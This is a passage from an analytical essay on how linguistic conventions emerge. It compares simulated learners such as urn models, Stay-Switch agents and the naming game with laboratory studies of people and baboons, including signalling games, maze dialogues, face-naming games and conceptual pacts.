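The networks' perfect record depends on carefully chosen learning rates. Before the main runs, Barr tried a wide range of values for the two rates (0.76 and 0.16 in the table above), with ten runs of 100 agents for each combination. Only 28 per cent of the combinations produced even one run that converged within 10,000 epochs. Convergence was most dependable when the rate for success was between 3 and 10 times the other rate, and Barr used the best pair for everything that followed. This doesn't weaken the possibility claim, but anyone making the explanation claim would have to show that people learn at similar rates.

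Both rules also favour one-to-one codes by design. Stay-Switch agents can hold only unambiguous codes, so they can't get stuck with an ambiguous one, as Barrett's urn learners sometimes did. They only have to agree on which code to use. The networks can hold ambiguous codes, but each success weakens the links between that meaning and other words. Barr justifies this by noting that children learning words seem to assume each thing has only one name. The assumption is reasonable, but it builds in much of what a theory of meaning would need to explain. Spike and colleagues found that every model they compared needed some bias against ambiguity, either in the learner or in how rewards worked.

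The agents also begin with the same four meanings and the same four words, and no others can appear. Barr concedes that real languages are open-ended and that his games are vastly simpler. A large vocabulary is a much bigger obstacle to convergence than a large population. In the framework of Spike and colleagues, doubling the number of agents roughly doubled the total number of interactions needed, so each agent took part in about as many as before. Doubling the number of meanings and signals roughly quadrupled the total. By that pattern, 160 meanings would take about a thousand times as many interactions as five.

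Barr never varied the feedback, which is always correct, so both agents know after every word whether the listener understood. People often have to guess, and two people can leave a conversation each wrongly believing that they agreed. Spike and colleagues point out that Barr describes an interaction between two agents but leaves its workings unexplained. Something outside the model has to compare what the speaker meant with what the listener understood.

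The results are also hard to apply to people because the two rules respond differently to small neighbourhoods, which made Stay-Switch reliable but caused the networks to fail. Barr's general lesson, that limits on what agents know can help a community coordinate, therefore holds for only one of his rules when the limit is on the number of partners. The simulations don't show which rule is closer to human learning.

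Barr considers the objection that his agents all have the same learning rule, rates, and set of words and meanings. He replies that sharing these things doesn't amount to common knowledge, because no agent represents what other agents believe or what the group generally does. This is right by Lewis's definition, but it doesn't answer Sugden's worry about where a shared way of learning comes from.

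### The word a speaker takes to the next stranger

Barr accepts that people know things about their conventions. He cites research by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss in which people estimated quite well what others in their community knew, though they tended to assume that others shared their own knowledge. He also accepts that people, unlike birds in a flock, can notice patterns in their own society and use them. He adds that a sense of belonging to a community may come from noticing shared habits, so it needn't exist before those habits do. He agrees that working out what each partner expects seems the best thing to do for someone who meets a series of isolated partners who never form a community.

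He and Lewis do disagree about one thing that an experiment could test. Suppose a woman believes that everyone in her community calls a hare "toma". She spends an afternoon with a man who always calls it "gavu", and she adopts his word so that they can work together. That evening she has to talk about a hare with a stranger from her own community.

On Lewis's account she says "toma", because one man's odd habit gives her little reason to expect the same from the next person, and what she takes to be common knowledge outweighs her recent memory of "gavu". Barr's agents would say "gavu", because they repeat whatever has worked lately, regardless of who their partner is. Barr admits that game theory would count this as a mistake, but in his simulations it carries words from one conversation to the next, and the population couldn't converge without it.

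The test works best when the woman has met one nonconformist many times. If she has instead met five different people who all say "gavu", she has some evidence that the community is changing, and under Lewis's theory she could also expect "gavu" from a stranger. Barr's agents can't tell five people from one person met five times, so they should use the word with a stranger equally often in both cases. A speaker who keeps track of the community should use it more often after meeting the five.

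## Do people learn signals the way the simulated agents do?

Barrett's urn learners, Barr's networks and his Stay-Switch agents can all arrive at a shared code, but in different ways and at very different speeds. Any one of them is enough to support the possibility claim, but the explanation claim requires evidence about which of them, if any, people resemble. Economists and philosophers have looked for this evidence by paying people to play the lantern game on computers, with meaningless symbols in place of lanterns.

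### Twelve people and a few symbols

Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues ran 20 sessions of 12 students each (*David Lewis in the Lab*). Cochran and Barrett ran 16 sessions of 12 people with almost the same design, but varied the number of signals (*How signaling conventions are established*, 2020).

In each session, six people acted as senders and six as receivers, and the program paired them at random every round. The sender saw a symbol that served as the state and chose another symbol to send. The receiver saw only the signal and guessed the state. Both players then saw the state, the signal and the guess, but not the other pairs' results. A game usually lasted 60 rounds, so each sender met each receiver about ten times.

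The experimenters tried to make players rely only on past experience. They picked symbols with no obvious links between them, shuffled the order of the buttons and avoided the words "sender" and "receiver". Players earned $4 for a success and $1 for a failure in two randomly chosen rounds of each game, so they had a reason to try.

| States | Signals | Groups that reached a convention | Experiment |
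|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equally likely | two | 4 of 4 | Bruner and colleagues |
| Two, equally likely | two | 7 of 8 | Cochran and Barrett |
| Two, equally likely | three | 6 of 8 | Cochran and Barrett |
| Two, equally likely | six | 5 of 8 | Cochran and Barrett |
| Two, one with probability 0.7 | two | 7 of 8 | Bruner and colleagues |
| Two, one with probability 0.9 | two | 4 of 8 | Bruner and colleagues |
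| Three, equally likely | three | 3 of 10 | Bruner and colleagues |
| Three, equally likely | two | 3 of 12 | Cochran and Barrett |

In the last game, no code can succeed more than two-thirds of the time, so the table shows how many groups came close to that limit.

Even the successful groups rarely communicated perfectly, because a few people forgot, experimented or refused to change. One sender kept using the same signal for both states after all the receivers had settled on a separate meaning for each signal. Groups with more signals than states nearly always ended up with synonyms. Most senders stuck to one signal per state, but different senders chose different ones, and the receivers had to remember them all.

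The theory of reinforcement predicts some of these results. Simple learners are more likely to pool when one state is much more common than the other, and people were too. In one group with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the receivers almost completely ignored the signals and guessed the common state. But a sender in that game saw the rare state only about six times in 60 rounds, so some groups may have run out of time. Groups in the three-state game showed no sign of the pooling equilibria that trap urn learners. All ten did better in their last ten rounds than in their first ten, and the seven that hadn't reached a signalling system still seemed to be learning.

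### Too fast for urns

Bruner and colleagues also had simulated urn learners play the same games in groups of 12. With two equally likely states, the urn learners took 6,789 rounds on average to get within 5 per cent of the best possible result. Most of the human players were using their group's code by about round 30. Cochran and Barrett likewise found that people were about a hundred times faster than urn learners.

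The games that are hard for people also differ from those that are hard for urn learners. Urn learners had more trouble with two unequally likely states than with three equally likely ones, while people found three states much harder. With two states, urn learners learn faster with three signals than with two, and fastest with four. People were fastest with two signals and slowest with six, apparently because with more signals the receivers had more to remember and saw each one less often.

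People and urn learners differ most clearly after their first success. An urn learner with *m* options repeats its first successful choice with probability 2/(*m* + 1). Cochran and Barrett counted how many people repeated theirs the next time they faced the same state or signal.

| States and signals | Senders who repeated | Urn prediction | Receivers who repeated | Urn prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
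| 2 and 2 | 90% | 67% | 92% | 67% |
| 2 and 3 | 98% | 50% | 79% | 67% |
| 2 and 6 | 83% | 29% | 88% | 67% |
| 3 and 2 | 79% | 67% | 67% | 50% |

Chance could explain the gap for receivers in the game with three signals, but hardly any of the other gaps. Most people committed to a choice after a single success, whereas an urn learner only becomes more likely to repeat it.

### Keeping a choice until it keeps failing

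People also gave up a choice that had worked well if it then failed a few times in a row. Cochran and Barrett concluded that most of them were using something like win-stay/lose-shift with inertia. A player who follows this rule keeps the same response to a given state or signal until it has failed a certain number of times in a row, then switches to a different one. That number is the player's inertia.

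Suppose the sexton has an inertia of 2 and hangs one lantern for land. A failed land warning brings his count to 1. If the next land warning succeeds, the count goes back to 0, and if it fails, he changes to two lanterns for land. Sea nights in between don't affect the count for land.

The rule is quick because the sexton, unlike an urn learner, has no accumulated experience for new results to outweigh. His inertia keeps a single misread lantern from undoing a working code.

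Without inertia, the rule can fail completely in the simplest game. Suppose both players switch after every failure, and a land warning with one lantern fails. The sexton changes to two lanterns for land, and Revere starts reading one lantern as land. They still don't have a signalling system, which requires Revere to read only the sexton's land signal as land. The same mismatch follows a failed sea warning, so no failure can lead to a signalling system. Since the players change only after failures, they can have such a system only if they start with one, as 2 of the 16 possible pairings of their rules do.

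*The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* calls this the revolving-door problem and proves that it occurs only in this case. With equal numbers of states, signals and acts, two players following the rule reach a signalling system with probability 1 if at least one of them has an inertia of 2 or more, or if there are more than two states. If the sexton waits before switching and Revere doesn't, Revere can adapt while the sexton's signals stay the same. In simulations, higher inertia often made learning faster and steadier, because the players kept the parts of their code that worked while they repaired the rest.

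The rule also explains why people struggled with three states and two signals. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for either of the other states, and Revere reads two lanterns as sea. No code can do better, but this one fails every time the soldiers stay at home. After enough of those failures, the sexton moves "at home" to one lantern, or Revere starts reading two lanterns as "at home", and the part of the code that worked breaks down. Players who abandon failing choices therefore can't settle on any code. Urn learners do much better. In simulations of a million plays, 99 per cent of groups succeeded at least 65 per cent of the time, close to the maximum of 67 per cent. Four groups of people played an extra 30 rounds and did no better.

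Cochran and Barrett compared the average success of their human groups over time with simulations of the two-state, two-signal game. Simulated players with an inertia of 2 came more than eight times closer to the human curve than urn learners did. This result is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only the seven groups that converged, and because the urn learners add a single ball after each success, which makes them about the slowest learners they could have used for comparison.

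### A faster kind of reinforcement

A learner that added more balls after a success would commit sooner. If a success adds 15 balls, a sender repeats its first success 94 per cent of the time with two signals, 89 per cent with three and 76 per cent with six. People did so 90, 98 and 83 per cent of the time, which is fairly close given that each figure comes from only 48 senders. Strict win-stay predicts 100 per cent in every case. Neither rule explains why people repeated their first success less often in the game with too few signals.

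Large rewards alone would make simulated learners too slow to switch options. After ten successes worth 15 balls each, an urn with two options holds 151 balls of one kind and one of the other, so a learner that ignores failure will almost never try the alternative, whereas people tried it after a few failures in a row. To match people, the learner must also lose balls after failures or forget old results. Cochran and Barrett concede that a reinforcement rule adjusted in these ways would behave much like theirs, and claim only that their rule describes people better than gradual reinforcement does. Their follow-up paper calls people's use of the rule "a remarkable adaptation", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

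The rule can also fit many patterns of behavior, because each player can have a different inertia, which can change during the game. Someone who switches after one failure early on and after five later still counts as following the rule, and only switching after a success clearly breaks it. Some people didn't follow it. One sender dropped signals immediately after they had worked, another seemed to be testing small changes and keeping those that helped, and a few followed strategies that the researchers couldn't identify.

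Earlier evidence for reinforcement came from comparing it with a different alternative, belief-based learning. *Learning and Communication in Sender-Receiver Games*, by Blume, DeJong and colleagues, tested both models on data from signalling games played in groups. In the stimulus-response model, players repeat what has paid off. In the belief-based model, they use past play to form expectations of what others will do and choose the best reply. When players shared the same interests and could see the group's past choices, both models fitted reasonably well. When they couldn't see those choices, the tests accepted the stimulus-response model and rejected the belief-based one.

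This supports Barr and Skyrms against Lewis, because it suggests that players can learn a code without predicting one another. It doesn't conflict with the case for win-stay/lose-shift, which involves no predictions either. Together, the two findings favour a model in which learners respond to their own outcomes and give the latest ones far more weight than an ordinary urn model does.

But people weren't only responding to results. When senders with three or six signals gave up a signal, they tended to replace it with one they weren't already using for the other state. With only two signals, some senders swapped the meanings of both. A sexton who responded only to results might switch land to two lanterns while still using two for sea, and Revere couldn't tell which he meant. People often avoided that mistake, as Barr's Stay-Switch agents do by design. People seem to have known, before any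 signal had a meaning, that different states need different signals. That knowledge probably comes from already having a language, so it doesn't help explain how anyone could have acquired a first language.

Some senders also seem to have counted on receivers to adapt. Three never changed their original signals, and one sender explained afterwards that she had chosen her code and left the receivers to learn it. No receiver stuck to their first guesses. Senders as a group were slightly slower to change than receivers, which makes sense because a code settles sooner when one side doesn't change.

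### Taking turns

Reinforcement models also reproduce some conventions that don't involve signals. In the volunteer's dilemma, one member of a group has to make a sacrifice so that everyone benefits. When the sacrifice is the same for everybody, groups of people come to take turns. When it is smaller for one member, that person ends up volunteering most of the time. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions* (2022) compares three classes of reinforcement model with these findings and concludes that such models can account for them. The models fit better when the agents gave more weight to immediate rewards than to future ones.

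The agents coordinated more easily when they could choose among whole sequences of actions, and when they favoured sequences that shared the burden equally. An agent that already has "take turns" among its options only has to learn that it works well. The models therefore explain how a group selects a convention better than how anyone thinks of it in the first place.

In *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues fitted a reinforcement model to data from Hawkins and Goldstone, who had 284 pairs play a game called the Battle of the Exes. In the game, two former partners want coffee at the same time. One café is better, but if they meet, neither gets anything. In one version, players couldn't change course after choosing a café. In the other, they steered towards a café on the screen and could turn away when they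 saw a collision coming.

Freire and colleagues gave their agents a learning layer that chose a café based on what had happened in the previous round. In the version with steering, a second layer, made up of built-in reflexes, pulled the agents towards the cafés and made them swerve away from each other. The table shows the share of the available money that pairs earned.

| Version | People | Agents |
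|---|---|---|
| No steering | about 70% | about 45% |
| Steering | about 85% | about 87% |

With reflexive steering, the agents earned as much as people did. With only the learning layer, they earned slightly less than the 50 per cent that two people would earn by tossing coins, since those people would collide half the time. The reflexes therefore seem to account for most of the agents' success. In every condition, the outcomes of successive rounds were also much less predictable for agents than for people, although some pairs of agents did settle into taking turns or into letting one of them always have the better café. The researchers chose the learning rates to fit the human data, so even the good results are not an independent test. This is fair evidence that quick reactions help people avoid a clash, but weak evidence that people learn conventions as these agents do.

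### When knowing more slows people down

If people learn only which choices succeed, they shouldn't need to know why those choices succeed. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, tested this with 40 pairs of students. On each trial, both players saw the same two coloured squares, drawn from a set of seven colours, and scored only if they clicked the same colour. The squares often appeared on opposite sides for the two players, so always clicking left would not work reliably. A pair could succeed every time by ranking the colours in the same order, and there were 5,040 possible orders.

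Half the pairs knew that matching colours would score, while the others knew only that the result depended on both players' choices. Nine of the 20 informed pairs developed a shared ranking, as did 10 of the other 20, although Mohan and Biro had expected the informed pairs to do better. Among the pairs that developed a ranking, the informed ones took about twice as long, averaging 151 trials compared with 70. Each average is based on only nine or ten pairs.

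Mohan and Biro suspect that informed players focused more on each other and overcorrected. If one picks blue and the other pink, each may try to accommodate the other by switching colours next time, so they fail to match again. Uninformed players might instead have learned which colours tended to be rewarded. If one player leans towards blue, the other is rewarded more often for choosing blue and so chooses it more, which makes blue more rewarding for the first player too.

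The players' own accounts of their play didn't support this explanation. Informed pairs were no more likely than uninformed ones to report thinking about their partner's strategy, and the level of strategy that pairs reported didn't predict how soon they developed a ranking. The reports were free-form and varied a lot in detail, so they aren't strong evidence against the explanation either. The evidence for the difference in speed is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

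The experiment also shows how copying can look like a convention. Some pairs could see each other's screens. In three of them, both players' choices seemed to follow the same ranking, but the shared ranking disappeared once a partition hid the screens. One player had probably been following a ranking while the other clicked on whatever their partner chose.

Later, 21 players from successful pairs came back and played with newcomers. These new pairs developed a ranking after 121 trials on average, compared with 175 for similar pairs of beginners, but it was different from the one the returning player had used. After a gap of six weeks or more, only two of the 21 could remember their old ranking reasonably well. Barr's agents carry a particular word from one partner to the next, whereas these players carried over the idea that a ranking was the way to win.

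Mohan and Biro took the task from a study of baboons. In *The experimental emergence of convention in a non-human primate*, Formaux, Paleressompoulle and colleagues let pairs of Guinea baboons play it on touch screens for rewards, with changing partners. According to Aix-Marseille Université, the whole group shared the same rules within about three days. *Experiment gives rise to social conventions between baboons*, a statement from the French national research organisation CNRS, adds that the group's performance hardly suffered when the baboons could no longer see each other. They also formed a ranking for a new set of colours without ever seeing their partner's choices.

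Formaux and colleagues conclude that imitation may not be necessary for conventions and that "positive reinforcement is enough". Their result is stronger evidence than any simulation that reinforcement can produce conventions, because nobody programmed the baboons with a learning rule chosen to make them converge. It is weaker evidence about people, who may think about a partner even when they would do better not to.

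### Telling the rules apart

The signalling experiments rule out gradual reinforcement as an account of how people learn a small code. They don't settle whether people count recent failures or learn from rewards with a short memory. If people count failures and their inertia is fixed, a signal that has worked 20 times should be as easy to dislodge as one that has worked twice. If they accumulate rewards, they should hold on to the more successful signal for longer. In Cochran and Barrett's game with three signals, people became slower to change in later rounds, which looks like accumulation. But Cochran and Barrett suggest that the players may also have tired of rethinking their codes.

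These experiments also don't separate learning from success and label matching. After every round, the receiver saw which state the sender had been signalling. A receiver who had guessed wrong could therefore adopt the sender's meaning, as an agent does when someone says "toma" and points at a hare. With two states, an experimenter can't withhold this information, because knowing that a guess was wrong reveals the right answer. With three or more, an experimenter could tell players only whether they had succeeded, and compare how quickly they learned.

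The instructions also helped the players. Everyone in a session learned the rules at the start and could assume that the others had too, so the players had something close to common knowledge of the problem, though not of its solution. Mohan and Biro's uninformed pairs had less of this knowledge, but they still knew that a partner's choices mattered. Mohan and Biro propose testing people who don't know they have a partner. If learning from rewards is what makes a shared ranking emerge quickly, those pairs should develop one fastest.

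## Do human groups settle on one convention through pairwise contact?

Barr's agents settled on one code in populations of thousands, although each agent interacted with only one partner at a time. Ten years earlier, psychologists had put people in a similar position using a maze game. More recent studies have run naming games online with groups of up to 96 people.

### Two people in a maze

Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, had 29 pairs of Glasgow undergraduates play a cooperative computer game. The players sat in separate rooms, and each had to move a marker through a maze of boxes joined by paths to reach a goal. Gates blocked some paths, and neither player could see the other's marker. To open a closed gate, a player had to get the partner to move into a "switch" box that only the first player could see. The players therefore had to keep telling each other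 where they were, and they did so in four ways.

| Type of description | Example | Share of 1,396 descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Path | from the bottom right, "two along and two up" | 37% |
| Co-ordinate | "C 4" | 23% |
| Line | "Third bottom line, third box from the right" | 23% |
| Figural | the top left corner of "the rectangle at the bottom right" | 17% |

Partners came to use the same types of description. Of the 20 pairs that could be compared across two games, 10 favoured the same type in the first game and 19 did in the second, where fewer than a third would be expected to match by chance. They rarely reached this agreement through discussion. Players explicitly negotiated a scheme in only 15 of the 56 games, usually after considerable trouble, and then used it for only 59 per cent of their later descriptions in that game.

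Garrod and Anderson proposed a simpler mechanism, in which speakers describe their position using the scheme they needed to understand their partner's last description. This is label matching applied to a way of talking instead of a single word, and it spares speakers from working out what the listener knows.

Garrod and Anderson point out two weaknesses in matching a partner's descriptions. Partners can match descriptions without matching meanings, since the centre of a five-by-five maze is "C 3" whichever corner one counts from. And two people who always match each other can never improve their scheme. Some pairs avoided this problem by letting one player lead. In one game, a player switched from horizontal lines to vertical ones, still calling them "rows", and his partner went along with it. The leader queried the follower's descriptions whenever they differed from his own, but the follower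 never queried his.

The schemes also weren't equally good. The number of players who mainly used figural descriptions fell from nine in their first game to two in their second, while the number who mainly used co-ordinates rose from four to eleven. Matching explains why two partners ended up with the same scheme, but not why so many pairs moved towards co-ordinates.

### From pairs to a community

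Garrod and Doherty (1994) asked whether a whole group would converge in the same way. They compared isolated pairs, who always played together, with two groups whose members changed partners every game. In the community group, partners came from one small pool, so two people who had never met soon had partners in common. In the control group, partners came from a much larger pool, and the experimenters arranged the pairings to prevent any shared history from building up.

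The community converged quickly and strongly on one type of description, and the control group did not. Practice at talking to strangers can't explain this difference, because the control players had just as many new partners. Healey (1997), in *Expertise or Expert-ese?*, notes that the community converged when its average member had met fewer than half of the others. Its descriptions also became more abstract and systematic than those of the isolated pairs.

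Nobody told the players that their partners formed a community, but Barr concedes that they may have inferred it from how alike their partners sounded. A player whose last three partners had all used co-ordinates could easily have done so. However, this evidence appears only once partners have begun to agree, so the inference could hardly have started the convergence, though it could have helped to complete it.

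Experienced players might also adopt co-ordinates independently, simply because they are the best solution to the maze, and the group would then look as if it had a convention. Healey tested this with 48 students and a paper version of the task, in which one person described a marked box so that the other could mark it too. He divided the students into sub-groups of eight. In each of the first five rounds, everyone worked with a new partner from their own sub-group. In the sixth round, half of the pairs combined people from different sub-groups.

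The mixed pairs had as much practice as the others, completed about as many items and made about as many errors. But they had to clarify or rephrase 51 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 21 per cent for pairs from a single sub-group. They also went back to describing shapes about as often as beginners did. With only 12 pairs of each kind, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is still good evidence that each sub-group had developed its own habits.

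When Healey asked afterwards, no one reported noticing the sub-groups. So people can apparently pick up a group's way of speaking without knowing who belongs to it. The participants may still have had some idea of a group, since they all worked in the same large room and could see others doing the same task.

The mixed pairs also fell back on ordinary English, which they already shared before the experiment, when their specialised descriptions failed. Barr's simulated agents can't do this because they have no earlier language.

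### Naming a face

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) tested many more people on a task closer to the naming game. In each round, two players saw the same picture of a face and had 20 seconds to type a name for it. If the names matched, each player gained 50 cents. If not, each lost 25 cents, though nobody could go into debt. The players then saw what the other had typed and moved on to another partner. The face stayed the same throughout.

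The players didn't know who their partner was, how many people were in the game or how many of them they could meet, and they earned nothing for agreement across the group. Centola and Baronchelli placed them on one of three networks. In some trials, each player could meet only the four nearest people on a ring. In others, each player had four contacts chosen at random, and in the rest, anyone could meet anyone. The table covers the 13 trials with 24, 48 or 96 players.

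| Who could meet | Trials | Average share using the most popular name |
|---|---|---|
| Four nearest neighbours on a ring | 4 | 30% |
| Four random contacts | 3 | 33% |
| Everyone | 6 | 96% |

Players on the ring did better at first because they kept meeting the same people, and in some trials half of their rounds succeeded by round 4. But their success rate never rose above 75 per cent, and no name ever spread to more than 45 per cent of a group. Where anyone could meet anyone, early success was rarer, but in the groups of 24 one name had spread to over 60 per cent of the players by round 12 and to all of them by round 22. A single group of 96 converged in about the same time, though by round 25 a player in that group could have met at most 25 of the other 95.

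Standing out from the start is unlikely to explain why one name won. When players could type anything, every group came up with more names than it had members. In two further trials, included in the table, players could only choose from ten popular names, listed in a different order for each player, and the results were much the same.

The naming game predicts that the divided groups would eventually have agreed too. In Centola and Baronchelli's simulations of 48 agents, those with random contacts converged after about 180 rounds and those on a ring after more than 1,000. The human participants played about 25 to 30 rounds. The experiment therefore confirms that having only a few contacts slows convergence, but it leaves open whether such groups of people ever converge.

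### What the players knew about their group

After five of the trials, Centola and Baronchelli asked the players how many people had been in the game and how many they had met. The answers, adjusted for the number of rounds played, didn't differ significantly between the networks or group sizes. In the groups where anyone could meet anyone, every player who answered could identify the most popular name, but none knew how many people used it.

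The researchers hid the group's size, but the players knew there was a group. When they signed up, they were given a time to come back and play with a group of anonymous people, and their screens showed a column of other players' icons that was the same in every condition. Lewis's account doesn't require anyone to know the group's size, and hearing "Emma" from eight strangers in a row would be reason enough to expect it from the ninth.

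The group converged on one name even though no one led it, announced its progress or paid it for agreeing, so the experiment rules out those explanations. Like the baboons' shared rankings, this result is better evidence for the possibility claim than a simulation is. Whether it also supports the explanation claim depends on what the players were doing when they picked a name.

### Which rule were the players following?

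Centola and Baronchelli compared each choice with the minimal naming game. From a player's history, they worked out which names an agent in the same position would still have on its list. Players chose one of those names in 95 per cent of cases. Simulated groups whose agents followed the rules 95 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random behaved just like groups whose agents always followed them.

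How much this supports the model depends on what other rules would have predicted. Suppose a player has typed "Mia" in all five rounds, and her partners typed, in order, "Emma", "Emma", "Emma", "Mia" and "Ava".

| Rule | Next name |
|---|---|
| Copy the last partner | Ava |
| Repeat the name that last matched | Mia |
| Choose the name most partners have used | Emma |
| Naming game | Mia or Ava |

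The match in the fourth round wiped "Emma" from the list, so the test would count "Emma" as a mistake. A high score is therefore some evidence that people don't tally everything they have heard, and Centola and Baronchelli conclude that recent successes mattered more than the full history. But a player who always copied the last partner would score 100 per cent, and so would one who always repeated the last name that matched. The test is also easy to pass early and late in the game. Early on, a player who hasn't yet matched anyone can choose any name she has used or heard. Near the end of a successful trial, everyone is typing the same name and all the rules predict it.

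Other features of the experiment do rule out pure copying. Both players type at the same moment, so if each adopted the name the other had typed, they would swap names. The number of people holding each name would never change, and the group could not converge.

People might instead copy only some of the time, so that each name's popularity drifts at random. Based on growth rates in the simulations, a group of 96 would then need about four times as many rounds to agree as a group of 24, compared with about twice as many in the naming game. The group of 96 took about as long as the groups of 24, which is closer to the naming game's prediction than to random drift's, but this was only one trial.

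A serious rival to the naming game remains the explanation that players guess which name their next partner will use from the names their last few partners used. Such players would make many of the same choices as the naming game's agents, and would also give the more common name an advantage. Unlike those agents, they would have an expectation about other people, which is the lowest level of Lewis's series.

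### Can a minority overturn a convention?

In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested how much disturbance an established convention can withstand. After a first phase in which a group could settle on a name, some members who were working for the experimenters began typing a different one. They continued until the game ended (Centola 2018, *Tipping Point Supplementary Materials*).

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) cites the result as support for a threshold of about 25 per cent, the size a committed minority must exceed to bring the rest of the group over to its convention. The paper reports that theoretical estimates of the threshold range from 10 to 40 per cent. Evidence from outside the laboratory varies even more, from 0.3 per cent for some changes in language and society to 30 to 40 per cent for gender conventions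 in company leadership.

The threshold says something about how much players take into account. Suppose that each ordinary player in a large group uses whichever name most of their last three partners used. If a share *y* of the group is typing the new name, the chance that at least two of the three partners did so is 3*y*² − 2*y*³. With a committed minority of size *c*, the group can settle at *y* only if

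*y* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(3*y*² − 2*y*³).

When *c* is below one ninth, the new name can stall at a low level. Above one ninth, the only solution is *y* = 1, so a minority of just over 11 per cent converts the whole group. If players go by their last five partners instead, the minority has to be about 16.5 per cent. Players who always knew what the whole group was doing, and only wanted to match their next partner, would not switch until half the group had.

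A threshold of 25 per cent is therefore consistent with people relying on a limited number of recent partners, as Barr's agents do, but also with people thinking ahead. A player who noticed that some partners never switched might decide that joining them was the only way to get everyone to match. The figure is also approximate, because the number of interactions left after the minority began promoting its alternative varied from trial to trial, and a group that kept its convention might have lost it with more time.

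### Drawings that need to be understood

Any name for a face is about as good as any other, but some signs are easier to understand than others. Researchers have studied this by having people draw a concept such as "parliament", without letters or numbers, for a partner to identify. As partners repeat the task, their drawings turn from pictures into simple symbols. This doesn't happen when one person draws the same thing repeatedly, so the change depends on interaction.

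Fay, Garrod and Roberts (2008) compared isolated pairs with communities and found that the communities' signs kept more of their resemblance to what they stood for. Two people who remember how a sign arose can use it even if it means nothing to outsiders, but a sign spreads better among newcomers if they can guess its meaning and remember it. A community's choice therefore depends partly on the sign's own merits, which the naming game leaves out by treating all words as equal.

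This kind of task also lets researchers separate the effects of copying and feedback. Fay and colleagues concluded in *How to Create Shared Symbols* that copying a partner's signs mainly made communication more successful, while feedback from the partner mainly made the signs more efficient. This finding supports label matching more directly than the shape of a group's curve does, because it concerns the effect of copying.

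When some options have an advantage, separate groups may also arrive at the same one. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola had groups sort unfamiliar things into categories. They found that separate groups tended to converge on similar categories when the groups were larger, although many theories predict that separate groups will drift apart. Agreement within one group is therefore weak evidence of a convention in the sense used here, since there may have been no equally good alternative. Healey's mixed pairs are stronger evidence because they show that groups with the same task and the same amount of practice had come to speak differently.

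### Finding out whether people think about the group

Players' choices can show whether they are copying, repeating what last worked, or counting everything they have heard. It is harder to tell counting from drawing a conclusion about the whole group, because a player doing either would type "Emma" in the example above.

An experimenter could distinguish these two explanations by telling some players that all their partners belong to one group and telling others nothing, while keeping what they hear from their partners the same. If people need only their own results, both sets of players should converge equally fast. If they reason about a community, the players who know they belong to one should generalise sooner from their first few partners to the next. Centola and Baronchelli gave all their players the same information, and Healey told none of his about the sub-groups, so neither experiment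 makes this comparison.

Another test is to compare a word heard from several people with one heard equally often from a single person, since Barr's agents and Lewis's speakers would respond differently. Garrod and Doherty came close to this by comparing a community with isolated pairs, but a complete test would also require players from both groups to play with a stranger afterwards.

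## Do people track which partners share a convention?

Centola and Baronchelli's players never knew who their partner was, so they had to treat every partner alike. In ordinary conversation people know who they are talking to, and friends or colleagues often share names that mean nothing to outsiders. Psychologists disagree about whether people remember that such a name works with a particular person, or only that they have used it recently. If people remember only their recent use, they should use the name with whoever they talk to next, as Barr predicted.

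### Habit or agreement

Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed in 2004 that partners match each other mainly through priming. Hearing a word makes it easier to produce soon afterwards, whether or not the hearer intends to copy it. *Priming and Conceptual Pacts in Overhearers' Adoption of Referring Expressions* (Behnel, Cummins and Sichelschmidt, 2013) describes this theory, called interactive alignment. In this theory, partners first converge on words and sentence structures, which leads them to the same picture of what they are discussing. They work out what they do and don't share only after a serious misunderstanding. The theory gives label matching a psychological cause that doesn't require anyone to remember who said what.

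Herbert Clark and his colleagues think that speakers coordinate more deliberately. On their account, both people must believe that the listener has understood, and they remember what has worked with each partner. Susan Brennan and Clark (1996) called the result a conceptual pact. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) describe this as a temporary agreement on how to think of an object, so it covers more than the choice of word. For example, two people who call an abstract shape "the ice skater" have agreed to see it as a person skating. A pact belongs to a pair, whereas a convention holds across a community. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) makes the same distinction and concludes that language models can match a partner's descriptions without forming pacts.

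Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, in *From Partners to Populations* (2023), recount one of Brennan and Clark's experiments. Speakers first had to pick out a shoe from among other kinds of object, so "the shoe" was enough. When the other objects were replaced with shoes, speakers switched to a more exact name, such as "the pennyloafer". Many kept using that name after the original objects came back, although "the shoe" would have worked again. This shows that people don't simply choose the shortest adequate name, but it can be explained either by priming, which would keep the latest name ready for use, or by a pact, which would still be in force.

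To tell the theories apart, an experimenter has to change the partner. In Metzing and Brennan's *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), listeners who were used to one name for an object heard a new one. According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), they found the new name harder to understand from the partner who had established the old one than from someone with whom they had no pact. If they had remembered only the old name, and not who used it, the new name should have been equally hard to understand from either person.

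People who repeatedly describe abstract shapes to the same listener soon need far fewer words. "The upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" can shrink to "martini" after three to six repetitions. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again as they and the new listener settled on names. Misunderstandings were rare throughout, at about 2.3 per cent.

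A speaker driven by priming alone would have said "martini" to the newcomer. But speakers could have produced this result without a detailed memory of each partner, by following the rule "explain things fully to anyone new."

Priming also doesn't easily explain why descriptions get shorter. Speakers who repeat themselves, or copy each other, could just as easily keep using the long version. Hawkins and colleagues point to experiments from the 1960s in which the listener couldn't speak, so the speaker had nothing to copy. Speakers still shortened their descriptions when they learned that the listener was choosing correctly, and kept them long when the listener kept making mistakes. In another study, people described the same things repeatedly for an imaginary partner who would read the descriptions later. Their descriptions didn't get shorter, and some grew longer.

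### Listeners who start from their own point of view

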